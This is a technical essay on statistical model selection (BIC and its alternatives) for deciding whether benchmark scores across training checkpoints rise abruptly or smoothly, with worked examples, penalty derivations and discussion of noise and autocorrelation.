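A sigmoid can still be the right choice for a particular purpose. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for correct solutions. They fit

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is compute, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling. Fitting $A$, $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ all at once proved difficult, so they laid a grid of 71 ceilings and 100 midpoints and solved for $B$ at each of the 7,100 combinations.

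They chose the sigmoid mainly because it predicts the ceiling well. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A sigmoid fitted to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 0.645, and leaving out the first 5,000 hours did not change that estimate. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, put the ceiling at 1.0, or at 0.74 without those early hours. The sigmoid's fitted $B$ of 1.70 means that compute has to grow about thirteenfold to take the gain from 10% to 90%, so the curve is gentle on a logarithmic axis.

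Khatri and colleagues report that the pass rate climbs quickly and almost linearly during roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours before it follows the sigmoid, and they start most fits after that point. This is sensible for forecasting a ceiling, and on the stable 100,000-hour run, including the early stretch barely changed the estimates. But the early stretch is the most interesting part of the run for detecting sudden change, and a procedure that excludes it cannot test whether the curve has a breakpoint there.

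Statisticians have long warned against inferring a mechanism from a good logistic fit. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) argues that the common S-curves are equivalent for practical prediction. It cites the mathematician William Feller's objection that normal and Cauchy distributions fit the same growth data at least as well as the logistic.

That equivalence does not hold for every shape. *Hierarchical Bayesian estimation of motor-evoked potential recruitment curves* (2024) compares curves that describe how a muscle's response changes as electrical or magnetic stimulation increases. The standard four-parameter logistic is symmetric, so it smooths over the sharp onset of the response and levels off too early. A line with a kink captures the onset but predicts poorly elsewhere. A hybrid with a definite threshold, followed by a smooth rise that levels off, predicted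 left-out data better than both, by at least three standard errors on each of three datasets from rats and humans. So with enough data, measurements can reveal a sharp onset, provided that one of the candidate curves has one.

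## How BIC chooses between the curves

The Bayesian information criterion, which Schwarz introduced in 1978, sets how much better a curve must fit to justify its extra parameters. For a curve with $k$ parameters and $n$ observations,

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln\hat{\mathcal L}+k\ln n,$$

where $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values. Lower is better. With 20 observations, an extra parameter has to reduce the first term by at least $\ln 20=3.0$ to be worth including.

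### Where the penalty comes from

BIC approximates the probability of the scores under a model as a whole, not only under its best-fitting curve. To calculate that probability exactly, an analyst needs a prior $\pi(\theta)$, a distribution that describes which parameter values $\theta$ were plausible before the data came in. The probability of the scores $y$ is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

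$$p(y\mid M)=\int \mathcal L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

A flexible model fits well at its best parameter values and badly at most others, and the bad values pull the average down. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, outline how this turns into a simple penalty when the sample is large:

1. The likelihood is concentrated around the best-fitting values $\hat\theta$, so the rest of the integral contributes almost nothing.
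2. Close to $\hat\theta$, the prior is nearly constant and the log-likelihood is nearly a parabola, $\ln\mathcal L(\theta)\approx\ln\hat{\mathcal L}-\frac n2(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}J(\theta-\hat\theta)$, where $J$ is the average curvature per observation.
3. The integrand is therefore a bell curve, and its integral is $\hat{\mathcal L}\,\pi(\hat\theta)\,(2\pi/n)^{k/2}\,|J|^{-1/2}$.
4. Multiplying the logarithm by $-2$ gives
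$$-2\ln p(y\mid M)\approx-2\ln\hat{\mathcal L}+k\ln n-k\ln 2\pi+\ln|J|-2\ln\pi(\hat\theta).$$

The last three terms stay the same size as $n$ grows. BIC leaves them out.

The $\ln n$ reflects how precisely $n$ data points determine an ordinary parameter. The uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so only about that fraction of the parameter's prior range still fits the data. Multiplying the log of that fraction by $-2$, as BIC does with the log-likelihood, gives $-2\ln(1/\sqrt n)=\ln n$.

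The terms BIC omits can be larger than its penalty. Suppose the only unknown is a constant score between 0 and 100, every value is equally plausible beforehand, and each of 20 measurements has a scatter of two points. The average likelihood is then 1.1% of the maximum, which is equivalent to a penalty of 9.0, compared with BIC's 3.0. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, describe a prior for which BIC is much more accurate. It is a bell curve centred on the simpler model's value and about as informative as a single measurement, so its standard deviation in this example would be two points.

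Kass and Raftery also give a rough rule for how much data the parabola in step 2 needs. They consider fewer than five observations per parameter worrisome and more than twenty usually enough. A four-parameter logistic with an unknown noise level has five parameters, so these limits are 25 and 100 checkpoints. A run with 20 checkpoints falls below the lower limit, while all 154 Pythia checkpoints would exceed the upper one.

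### Reading a difference as evidence

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probabilities under two models. Since BIC approximates $-2\ln p(y\mid M)$, a BIC difference of $\Delta$ corresponds to a Bayes factor of about $e^{\Delta/2}$ in favor of the model with the lower BIC. Kass and Raftery grade these differences as follows.

| Evidence for the model with the lower BIC | BIC difference | Bayes factor |
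|---|---|---|
| Not worth more than a bare mention | Below 2 | Below 3 |
| Positive | 2 to 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Strong | 6 to 10 | 20 to 150 |
| Very strong | Above 10 | Above 150 |

They adapted the scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who called a factor above 10 strong and one above 100 decisive. Raftery (1996) gives a practical reason for the change in *Approximate Bayes factors*. Switching between reasonable priors often moves a result by two grades on Jeffreys's scale, but rarely by more than one with the newer boundaries.

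A Bayes factor multiplies the odds the analyst held beforehand, so it is not itself the probability that a model is true. If a step seemed only a tenth as likely as a smooth curve, a BIC difference of 6 in favour of the step raises its odds to about two to one. How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. Kass and Raftery cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should reach odds of 1,000 to one to be conclusive in a criminal case.

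### Twenty checkpoints and an empty gap

For example, a run might last 20,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The first ten checkpoints score about 10% on a 1,000-question benchmark and the last ten score about 90%, with none scoring in between. Each score has a total scatter of two percentage points.

The step has three parameters, and the logistic has a fourth for its scale. If that scale is small, the logistic is flat at every checkpoint and fits exactly as well as the step. The likelihoods cancel, and the penalty alone decides the comparison:

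$$\mathrm{BIC}_{\text{logistic}}-\mathrm{BIC}_{\text{step}}=(4-3)\ln 20=3.0.$$

The odds of 4.5 to one are positive evidence for a step on Kass and Raftery's scale. But the scores would look the same whether the change took one weight update or several hundred. A transition in the middle of the gap could be up to about 660 training steps wide without noticeably changing the neighbouring scores.

The evidence looks even stronger if the analyst counts each answer as an observation. Twenty checkpoints with 1,000 answers each give 20,000 observations. Since $\ln 20{,}000=9.9$, the evidence is now graded strong, with odds of 141 to one. A benchmark with 1,102 questions would raise it to the top grade, although the extra questions add no information about what happened between the two middle checkpoints.

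As intended, BIC selects the simplest model consistent with the data. That choice does not measure how quickly the capability changed.

### Which number is the sample size?

Kass and Raftery say that $n$ should be the rate at which the curvature of the log-likelihood grows as data accumulate. For binomial data, they count individual trials rather than groups of trials. If answers were independent and scores differed from the curve only by chance, the right $n$ for ordinary parameters such as the two levels would be 20,000.

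Benchmark scores seldom meet those conditions. In the example, with 1,000 questions, chance alone produces a standard deviation of just under one point at an accuracy of 10% or 90%. The rest of the two-point scatter comes from differences between checkpoints. Ten times as many questions would increase the information in each score by only about 25%, so $n$ should not grow tenfold. The checkpoints also answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. Kass and Raftery warn that choosing $n$ is subtle when data vary at two levels, and that the choice can depend on the parameter being tested.

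The choice of $n$ also sets the prior, because BIC implicitly assumes a prior that carries as much information as one observation. The prior for a change in level has a standard deviation of two points if an observation is one checkpoint's score, and about 30 points if it is one answer. The wider prior is more realistic for a benchmark that can jump by 80 points, which is some reason to use the larger $n$, the number of answers, when testing whether the level changed at all.

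The case for counting answers no longer holds when comparing a step with a logistic curve, because the logistic's only extra parameter is its scale, which sets the speed of the transition. Even if chance explained all the scatter, asking ten times as many questions would only lower the widest transition compatible with the data from about 660 training steps to 490. Counting answers therefore makes the evidence look much stronger without adding much information about speed.

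For a least-squares fit to percentages, the number of checkpoints is the natural and safer choice of $n$. Counting answers instead raises the penalty for each extra parameter by $\ln 1{,}000=6.9$, more than a whole grade. An analyst who uses a binomial likelihood should report the comparison with both values of $n$. A preference that depends on the choice of $n$ is too weak to support a claim about the curve.

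### Why breakpoints are different

The derivation assumed that the log-likelihood is smooth and curved at its peak. With a step, the log-likelihood changes only when the step crosses a checkpoint, so it is flat at its maximum and lacks the curvature that step 2 of the derivation requires. In *Model selection in change-point like problems via a modified Bayes information criterion*, Siegmund gives this as the reason the classical argument does not apply.

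Counting the possible breakpoint positions gives a better penalty. *A statistical approach for array CGH data analysis*, a paper on detecting jumps in DNA copy number, points out that these positions are discrete and finite in number. With twenty checkpoints, the breakpoint can fall in any of 19 gaps. If all the gaps are equally plausible beforehand and only one fits, averaging over them divides the likelihood by 19, which adds $2\ln 19=5.9$ to $-2\ln p$. That is about twice the 3.0 that BIC adds for an ordinary parameter.

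The same factor of two follows from how precisely each parameter can be estimated. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2024) explains that the error in a step's estimated position stays within a roughly fixed number of observations, however long the series is. As a share of a series of $n$ observations, that error shrinks like $1/n$. An ordinary parameter's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so its penalty is half as large.

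The position of a continuous kink behaves more like an ordinary parameter, because moving the kink slightly changes the fitted line slightly, even if the kink stays between the same two checkpoints. If the slope really changes, the estimated position becomes more precise at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, and $\ln n$ is a reasonable large-sample penalty for it. *Trendy*, a program that fits connected lines to gene activity, counts parameters this way, with two for each kink.

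Steps and kinks share another difficulty, known as Davies's problem. If the level never changes, a step has height zero, and every position for it gives the same flat line. Likewise, every position for a kink gives the same straight line if the slope never changes. The usual theory for comparing a simple model with a more complex one doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the extra parameters are identifiable even when the simple model is true.

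Searching for the best place to put a step can turn up a false jump in noise. Suppose 20 scores vary randomly around a constant level and the analyst knows the size of the scatter. BIC favours a step if it reduces $-2\ln\hat{\mathcal L}$ by more than $2\ln 20=6.0$. At one gap between scores chosen in advance, noise alone produces a reduction this large 1.4% of the time. Trying all 19 gaps and keeping the best raises the chance of a false alarm to at most 19 times that, or 27%. The actual chance is lower because neighbouring gaps divide the scores in similar ways.

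BIC can still be useful for finding steps. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz present Yao's 1988 theorem that, with independent Gaussian noise and an upper limit on the number of steps, the probability that BIC finds the correct number approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The theorem assumes that the steps stay at fixed fractions of the series while new observations fill in the space between them. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz call this unrealistic for ordinary time series, which only grow at the end. It is more realistic for a training run, because engineers can repeat the run and save more checkpoints. But denser checkpoints may also show that an apparent step was a slope, and the theorem would then not apply because it assumes true steps.

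The theorem also holds for nearly any penalty that is at least as large as BIC's and grows more slowly than $n$. So even though BIC finds the right number of steps given enough data, that doesn't show that a difference of 3.0 means odds of 4.5 to one. In smaller samples, BIC can get the number of steps wrong. *A Selective Review on Information Criteria in Multiple Change Point Detection* describes simulations in which BIC found too many change points.

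### Penalties designed for breakpoints

Zhang and Siegmund published a modified BIC for steps in 2007. They gave the number, positions and sizes of the steps uniform priors, then approximated the resulting Bayes factor. As Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz report it, the penalty for $m$ steps, relative to a flat line and on the same scale as BIC, is

$$3m\ln n+\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\ln(q_j-q_{j-1}),$$

where $q_1,\dots,q_m$ are the positions as fractions of the series, $q_0=0$ and $q_{m+1}=1$. Ordinary BIC adds $2m\ln n$. In the modified version, each step adds $2\ln n$ for its position and $\ln n$ for the new level. The sum corrects for the fact that each level depends only on the observations in its own segment.

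This nearly removes the step's advantage in the worked example. A step halfway through the series now adds $3\ln n-2\ln 2$, compared with $3\ln n$ for the logistic's three extra parameters. The step's lead is $2\ln 2\approx 1.4$ for any $n$, which is not worth more than a bare mention. The logistic still receives its ordinary penalty, which is hard to justify when the data contain so little information about its scale.

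The modified criterion penalizes steps that lie close together less than steps spread evenly, because the sum becomes more negative when segments are short. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz call this counter-intuitive. They found that the criterion works less well when it is also used to choose the steps' positions. Zhang and Siegmund themselves used it only to choose among candidates that another algorithm had found.

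The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces the $\ln n$ in BIC's penalty with 2 and estimates how well a model would predict new data. *Change-point model selection via AIC* (Ninomiya, 2015) recalculates AIC for abrupt changes and finds that each change point should add 6 to the penalty, not 2. In the worked example, ordinary AIC puts the step ahead by 2 points. With the correction, the step's penalty rises from 6 to 10 while the logistic's stays at 8, which reverses the ranking and puts the logistic ahead by 2.

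**Segmented lines.** Kim and Kim (2016), in *Consistent model selection in segmented line regression*, noticed that BIC tended to choose too many segments, so they increased its penalty by the equivalent of one more parameter per segment. They proved that the stricter criterion selects the right number in large samples if the lines may jump at a breakpoint. For connected lines with kinks, they relied on simulations. Applying the same extra penalty to the step in the worked example would make the step and logistic tie.

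The US National Cancer Institute's *Data Dependent Selection (DDS)* describes the selection methods in Joinpoint, a program that fits connected lines to trends. Users can choose ordinary BIC, Kim and Kim's version (BIC3), Zhang and Siegmund's criterion or a permutation test. Another option uses BIC when the changes in slope are small, because a harsh penalty would miss them, and BIC3 when they are large. *Data-driven choice of a model selection method in joinpoint regression* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) developed a rule based on both criteria, and the National Cancer Institute has since made a weighted BIC the program's default. So even for kinks, where BIC has stronger theoretical support, specialists do not rely on one fixed penalty.

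**Singular models.** Drton and Plummer address the more general problem of parameters that lose their meaning when a simpler model is true. Their first example is a mixture of two bell curves with three unknowns (the two centres and the share of data in each). They simulated samples of 50 to 100 points and estimated the penalty from how fast the average likelihood fell relative to the true model's as $n$ grew. When the data came from two bell curves, the penalty grew as $2.98\ln n$, close to BIC's $3\ln n$ for three parameters. When the data came from only one, it grew as $1.62\ln n$ (theory predicts $1.5\ln n$), so BIC's penalty was about twice as large as it should have been.

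Similar reasoning applies to a four-parameter logistic when the true curve is flat. When the rise has zero height, its midpoint and scale have no effect, so only the level and the height need to match the data. If the prior keeps the midpoint and scale within the range where a rise would be visible, the appropriate penalty is about $2\ln n$, but BIC adds $4\ln n$. BIC can therefore penalize a gradual rise too heavily, even though it penalizes the position of a real step too lightly.

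The correct penalty depends on which model is true, which the analyst doesn't yet know. Drton and Plummer avoid this circularity by averaging the penalties for the different possible models, with weights that depend on the data. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, object that someone must first work out the right coefficients for each type of model, which limits the method's use. The underlying theory also requires a smooth likelihood, so it can cover the logistic but not the step.

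### AICc, cross-validation and full Bayesian comparison

AICc is a version of AIC with a correction for small samples:

$$\mathrm{AICc}=-2\ln\hat{\mathcal L}+2k+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}.$$

The last term grows quickly when $k$ is close to $n$. In the worked example, counting the noise level as a parameter, this term widens the step's lead from 2.0 to 3.6, which is larger than its lead under BIC. Like BIC, AICc treats the position of a step as an ordinary parameter, so it does not solve the problem at breakpoints.

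Cross-validation needs no penalty for extra parameters, because it tests each curve on checkpoints left out of the fit. On the twenty checkpoints, the step and a narrow logistic make practically the same predictions except next to the gap, where the remaining scores don't determine what either curve predicts. Cross-validation therefore doesn't reliably favour either curve, which is the right result. But few checkpoints lie near a transition, so most of the cross-validation score comes from flat stretches where every candidate curve predicts well. Correlated noise also makes a left-out score too easy to predict from its neighbours.

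A full Bayesian comparison calculates the average likelihood directly and makes the assumptions behind the result explicit. For the twenty checkpoints, suppose the two levels and the scatter are known and the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the run. The remaining choice is a prior for the transition width:

- If every width from 0 to 20,000 steps is equally plausible, the odds favour the step by about 65 to one. Under this prior, nearly all logistic transitions are thousands of steps wide, and the data rule those out.
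- If every doubling of the width between 1 and 20,000 steps is equally plausible, the odds are about 1.8 to one. More than half of the prior probability now lies on transitions too narrow to detect.

The same data provide good evidence against a slow transition but almost no evidence for a step over a fast transition.

| Method | Step's lead when both curves fit equally well |
|---|---|
| BIC, 20 observations | 3.0 |
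| BIC, 20,000 observations | 9.9 |
| Modified BIC, step halfway | 1.4 |
| AIC | 2.0 |
| AIC with Ninomiya's correction | −2.0 |
| AICc | 3.6 |
| Bayesian comparison, every width equally plausible | about 8 |
| Bayesian comparison, every doubling equally plausible | about 1 |

Exact Bayesian calculations are practical for curves of this length. *Exact posterior distributions over the segmentation space and model selection* (2010) gives formulas that cover every way of dividing a series into segments and produce intervals for the positions of the changes. Choosing good priors is harder. In *An Improved Bayesian Information Criterion for Multiple Change-Point Models*, Hannart and Naveau could base theirs on temperature records, where moved stations and new instruments cause artificial jumps about every 13 years, typically of 0.4°C. Their criterion outperformed several alternatives in simulations,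 mainly because they had information about how regularly the jumps occur. An analyst of training runs would need a similar record of past transitions and their widths.

In an example from Kass and Raftery, Raftery compared three models of how often Houston's ozone level exceeded a threshold between 1974 and 1986: a constant rate, a smooth decline and a sudden drop. The data favored the sudden drop over the smooth decline by about 135 to one, but over the constant rate by only 2.75 to one, so there was hardly any evidence of a change. Later analysis suggested that new measuring instruments might have caused the apparent drop. The candidates for a benchmark curve should likewise include a straight line, because strong odds against one poor alternative can look like proof of a jump.

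### Two applications from 2026

Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026) used BIC with segmented regression in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people label next, and the horizontal axis is the number of labelled examples. They tracked quantities such as how well the labelled examples represent the full dataset. They fitted one to five straight segments in four settings and concluded that learning passes through three phases.

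BIC does not support the number three. It was lowest at five segments, the most they tried, in all four settings:

| Segments | CIFAR-10 | ISIC | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −31,182 | −1,382 | −32,638 | −28,528 |
| 2 | −42,188 | −1,427 | −33,470 | −31,763 |
| 3 | −43,235 | −1,485 | −34,349 | −33,014 |
| 4 | −44,008 | −1,513 | −34,763 | −34,452 |
| 5 | −44,680 | −1,526 | −35,103 | −35,014 |

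CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs, ISIC contains images of skin lesions, and SimCLR is a method for training an image model without labels. Even the smallest gap between three and five segments, 41 points on ISIC, would count as very strong evidence for five. The researchers kept three because they considered it the best balance between simplicity and capturing the main phases. This choice overrides the criterion given in their method section for choosing the number of breakpoints, though three segments may be a reasonable way to describe the data.

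A smooth curve could produce this pattern. Straight segments only approximate a bend, and each additional segment improves the fit a little. With enough data, even a small improvement outweighs BIC's penalty for the extra parameters. The published values for CIFAR-10 match the least-squares formula with roughly 4,000 data points. With that many points, reducing the squared error by about 16% lowers BIC by 672. The candidates included no smooth curve, so the comparison could not show whether the breakpoints were real.

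The positions of the breaks also depend on the number of segments. On CIFAR-10, a three-segment fit has breaks at 5,000 and 8,300 labels, while a five-segment fit has them at 500, 4,200, 6,700 and 11,800. Comparisons of selection methods give better evidence for phases than the fit does. Machnio and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed most around the breakpoints, and that switching methods there worked better than using any single method throughout. This supports the idea that different methods suit different stages, but not that the stages begin abruptly.

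In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) directly compared a line, a logistic curve and a step. The horizontal axis was depth in the sequence of layers a language model uses to process its input. At each layer, Rahbar trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the model's internal activity. The index is the steepness $\beta$ of a four-parameter logistic curve fitted to the probes' accuracy. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available throughout the brain all at once.

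Rahbar's rule for abruptness allows for an undecided result. Unless the step beats the logistic by at least 4 AICc points, the data count as consistent with both a gradual transition and a true step. Few published comparisons include such a safeguard, but this one has a flaw. A logistic can match any step, so the step's lead can never exceed the difference between the penalties, provided that the software finds the best fit. With the noise level and the step's position counted as parameters, that difference is

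$$2+\frac{60}{n-6}-\frac{40}{n-5}.$$

For a model with 24 layers, the maximum is 3.2, so BIC cannot choose the step, however abrupt the change. For GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, the maximum is about 6, and BIC chooses the step whenever the two curves fit equally well. The maximum falls below 4 between 17 and 18 layers. The result for an unresolved jump therefore depends on the model's depth. Checking whether the likelihood stays flat as $\beta$ increases would avoid this dependence.

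The steepness values have a related problem, because 116 of the 504 fits reached the ceiling of 300 that Rahbar had set. At that ceiling, a transition is about 0.015 of a layer wide by the paper's formula, $4.39/\beta$. Without those fits, the average steepness was 77 for standard transformers, the usual design for language models, and 36 for Mamba, which lacks their attention mechanism. Both averages still imply widths well under one layer, where the data contain little information about the exact steepness. In a control experiment with shuffled labels, the average fell from 113 to 12. Steepness therefore depends on real structure in the text, but that doesn't make it a reliable measure of how abrupt a transition is.

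Rahbar also ran a step-detection algorithm on the index across 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the model with 410 million parameters, the algorithm placed a change at training step 256, with the average index rising from 40 to 66. It found no change in the model with 1.4 billion parameters, where the index reached about 291 early on and was near zero by step 4,000. Rahbar thinks these early extremes are probably fitting artefacts. The jump in the smaller model could be an artefact too, because its curve is made of the same kind of steepness estimates, and a poorly determined estimate can jump without a jump in what the model can do.

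## Checkpoint spacing, noise and the power to tell

BIC tends to favour a step over a logistic curve when the climb is too fast for the checkpoints to resolve.

Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.8 along a logistic curve, and an evaluator scores twelve equally spaced checkpoints. The midpoint of the rise falls halfway between the sixth and seventh checkpoints. Each score has noise with a known standard deviation of 0.03. The curve's scale $s$ is measured in units of the gap between checkpoints.

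Before noise is added, the logistic fits all twelve scores exactly. The best step fits the first six scores with their average and the last six with theirs. When $s$ is 0.25, the first six scores are 0.200 four times, then 0.201 and 0.272, and their average is 0.212. The step's squared errors add up to 0.0042 on each side. Dividing the total for both sides by $0.03^2$ gives 9.4, so twice the log-likelihood is 9.4 higher for the logistic than for the step. BIC's penalty for the logistic's extra parameter is $\ln 12=2.5$.

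| Scale $s$ (gaps) | Transition width (gaps) | Sixth score | Logistic's improvement | BIC's choice without noise | Chance that BIC picks the logistic with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.427 | 84 | Logistic | Nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.272 | 9.4 | Logistic | About 95% |
| 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.237 | 2.5 | Tie | About 60% |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.221 | 0.8 | Step | About 35% |
| 0 (a true step) | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | Step | About 13% |

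BIC switches to the step model once the transition is narrower than about 0.8 of the gap between checkpoints. That is about 800 training steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and about 4,000 with one every 5,000. An "abrupt" result therefore means that the transition was fast relative to the checkpoint spacing.

Closer checkpoint spacing lowers the limit more than reducing noise in the scores does. Doubling the number of checkpoints halves the limit, to about 0.4 of the original gap between checkpoints, while cutting the noise from 0.03 to 0.01 lowers it only to about 0.6 of that gap.

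The position of the midpoint matters too. If it coincides with a checkpoint, that checkpoint scores 0.5, ten standard deviations from both levels, and BIC rejects a single step by about 80 points. But if the transition is only a tenth as wide as the gap between checkpoints, a checkpoint will fall inside it only about one time in ten.

### Measuring the noise

A score's binomial standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $N$ is the number of questions. At 50% accuracy, this is 3.5 percentage points for 200 questions and 1.1 points for 2,000. At 20% or 80% accuracy, it is 2.8 and 0.9 points for the same two sizes. The noise in the example is about what a 200-question benchmark would produce.

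The formula describes how far a score may lie from the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. When checkpoints share their questions, much of this error cancels in the difference between two scores, and what matters is how many answers flip. If a share $b$ of the questions goes from wrong to right between two checkpoints and a share $c$ goes from right to wrong, the standard error of the change is

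$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose two checkpoints both score 50% on the same 200 questions, with 5% of the answers changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference is 2.2 percentage points. It would be 5.0 points if each checkpoint had a separate set of 200 questions. Reusing questions therefore makes small changes easier to detect, but the larger error still applies to any claim about ability beyond those 200 questions.

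Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. The models' answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong well after early training, and larger models were not consistently steadier. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints, the standard deviation of the largest model's scores ranged from 0.5 points in mathematical reasoning to 2.9 in multiple-choice questions. The standard deviation of its overall score was only 0.6 points, as one would expect if fluctuations in different categories partly cancel.

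Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured 30 benchmarks. For models with a billion parameters, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints. If those scores varied independently around a constant level, their standard deviation was about 0.4 points. The formula gives a larger value even for 2,000 questions, because it includes variation from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. By contrast, Heineman and colleagues point to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, as a benchmark with little sampling error but large swings between checkpoints. An analyst therefore can't infer the scatter around a curve from the number of questions alone.

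The example assumed that the noise was known, but estimating it takes many checkpoints. With five independent scores from a flat stretch, the estimated standard deviation is within 20% of the true value about 42% of the time. With twenty scores, this rises to about 78%. Heineman and colleagues report higher success rates for twenty checkpoints, usually above 90%, but they drew the twenty from the same 30 that served as the reference, so the two estimates shared data.

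Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces the noise. Heineman and colleagues found that it improved forecasts of a larger model's score on 20 of 30 tasks. But it is a poor way to prepare data for a breakpoint test. A moving average of five scores turns a step into a ramp five gaps long and gives neighbouring values a correlation of 0.8, even if the original noise was independent.

A finer scoring rule avoids this problem. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scores with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte of text. On Minerva MATH, the spread between models rose from 1.9 times the checkpoint noise to 88.6 times. However, the new score's curve may have a different shape from the accuracy curve.

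### When neighbouring scores drift together

Consecutive checkpoints come from the same run and have similar weights. If one is slightly better than the fitted curve, the next is likely to be better too. A run of such residuals looks like a small change of level. The simplest model of this serial correlation is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

$$\varepsilon_i=\phi\,\varepsilon_{i-1}+u_i.$$

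Each error is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous one plus an independent error $u_i$, so scores $h$ checkpoints apart have a correlation of $\phi^h$.

For the average of a long series, the equivalent number of independent scores is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}.$$

With 50 checkpoints and $\phi=0.6$, the effective number of independent scores is $50\times0.4/1.6=12.5$, so the standard error of the average is twice what it would be if all 50 scores were independent. The 0.6 is only an illustration, because published estimates for benchmark scores seem to be lacking. It is close to the 0.53 that *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) gives for the global temperature record.

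Putting 12.5 into BIC's penalty in place of 50 would make matters worse. It lowers the cost of each parameter from 3.9 to 2.5 and leaves the exaggerated improvement in fit untouched. The correction belongs in the likelihood:

$$-2\ln\mathcal L=n\ln(2\pi\sigma_u^2)-\ln(1-\phi^2)+\frac{(1-\phi^2)\varepsilon_1^2+\sum_{i=2}^{n}(\varepsilon_i-\phi\varepsilon_{i-1})^2}{\sigma_u^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual, the difference between score and curve, and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the fresh errors. The sum measures how far each residual is from the value predicted from the previous one, so a slow drift no longer counts as repeated evidence. Every candidate curve gains one parameter, $\phi$.

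For example, suppose 50 scores have a scatter of two points and a correlation of 0.6, and the true level rises by 2.5 points halfway through. Before noise is added, replacing a flat line with a step improves the fit by 19.5 under a likelihood that assumes independence. The BIC penalty for the step's two extra parameters is 7.8, so the evidence for a change looks very strong. Under the AR(1) likelihood, the improvement is only 6.6, which is less than the penalty, so the flat line has the lower BIC.

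Correlated noise also makes false alarms more common. If the level never changes, independent noise produces an improvement above 7.8 at one gap chosen in advance about 0.5% of the time. If the noise has a correlation of 0.6 but the analyst assumes independence, this happens about 14% of the time, even before searching the other gaps. Large jumps are much less affected, since a rise of 60 points stands out from two points of drift under either likelihood.

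Climate researchers often face this problem, because warm years tend to follow warm years. Beaulieu and Killick (2018), in *Distinguishing Trends and Shifts from Memory in Climate Data*, simulated 1,000 series for each of several patterns. They tested a popular method that compares successive segments with t-tests and assumes independent noise. When the level was constant, it falsely detected changes in over 34% of the series with independent noise and in 96% of those with autocorrelation. The 34% rate results from repeating a test with a 5% error rate at many places, and autocorrelation accounts for the rise to 96%. The method does not use BIC, so these rates do not carry over directly.

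A real record shows the same effect. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, fitted separate straight lines to one of the main global temperature series. When they assumed independent errors, they found an acceleration in the 1970s, another break around 2000 and a second acceleration in 2012. When they allowed for autocorrelation, they found no change after the 1970s. The residuals of the first fit were strongly autocorrelated, which violated the assumption of independence. An analyst of checkpoints can make the same check by plotting each residual against the previous one.

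The correction can also hide real changes. If a score jumps by four points halfway through a run and has independent noise with a standard deviation of two points, neighbouring values have a correlation of about 0.5 when measured around a single flat average. An analyst who estimates $\phi$ this way will mistake the jump for drift. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) gives an example from rainfall records with three apparent breaks. The estimate of $\phi$ is 0.55 if the calculation ignores the breaks, 0.27 if it accounts for them, and −0.27 with a method intended to be robust to them.

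The best safeguard is to fit $\phi$ together with each candidate curve and compare smooth and broken curves both with and without it. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, did this for 362 years of temperatures in central England. They preferred a change of trend in the late 1980s with independent errors to explanations based on autocorrelation. With 20 checkpoints, it may be impossible to tell a break from autocorrelation, and repeated runs would help more than another criterion.

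### How large a change BIC can find

Statistical power is the probability that a method detects a real change. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Li (2026) simulated series of 10 to 50 observations with one to three changes of level, then used BIC to choose the number of changes. Effect size here is the change in level divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The study concerns ecological monitoring, and Li modelled the noise on coral-reef surveys, but the series lengths are typical of checkpoint series.

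When there was a single change, BIC chose the right number of changes at least 80% of the time with an effect size of 2.0 and 30 observations, or 1.5 and 50 observations. With the 2.9-point scatter that Nishida and colleagues measured for multiple-choice questions, these effect sizes correspond to jumps of 5.8 and 4.4 points. With the 0.6-point scatter of the overall score, jumps of about one point would be enough.

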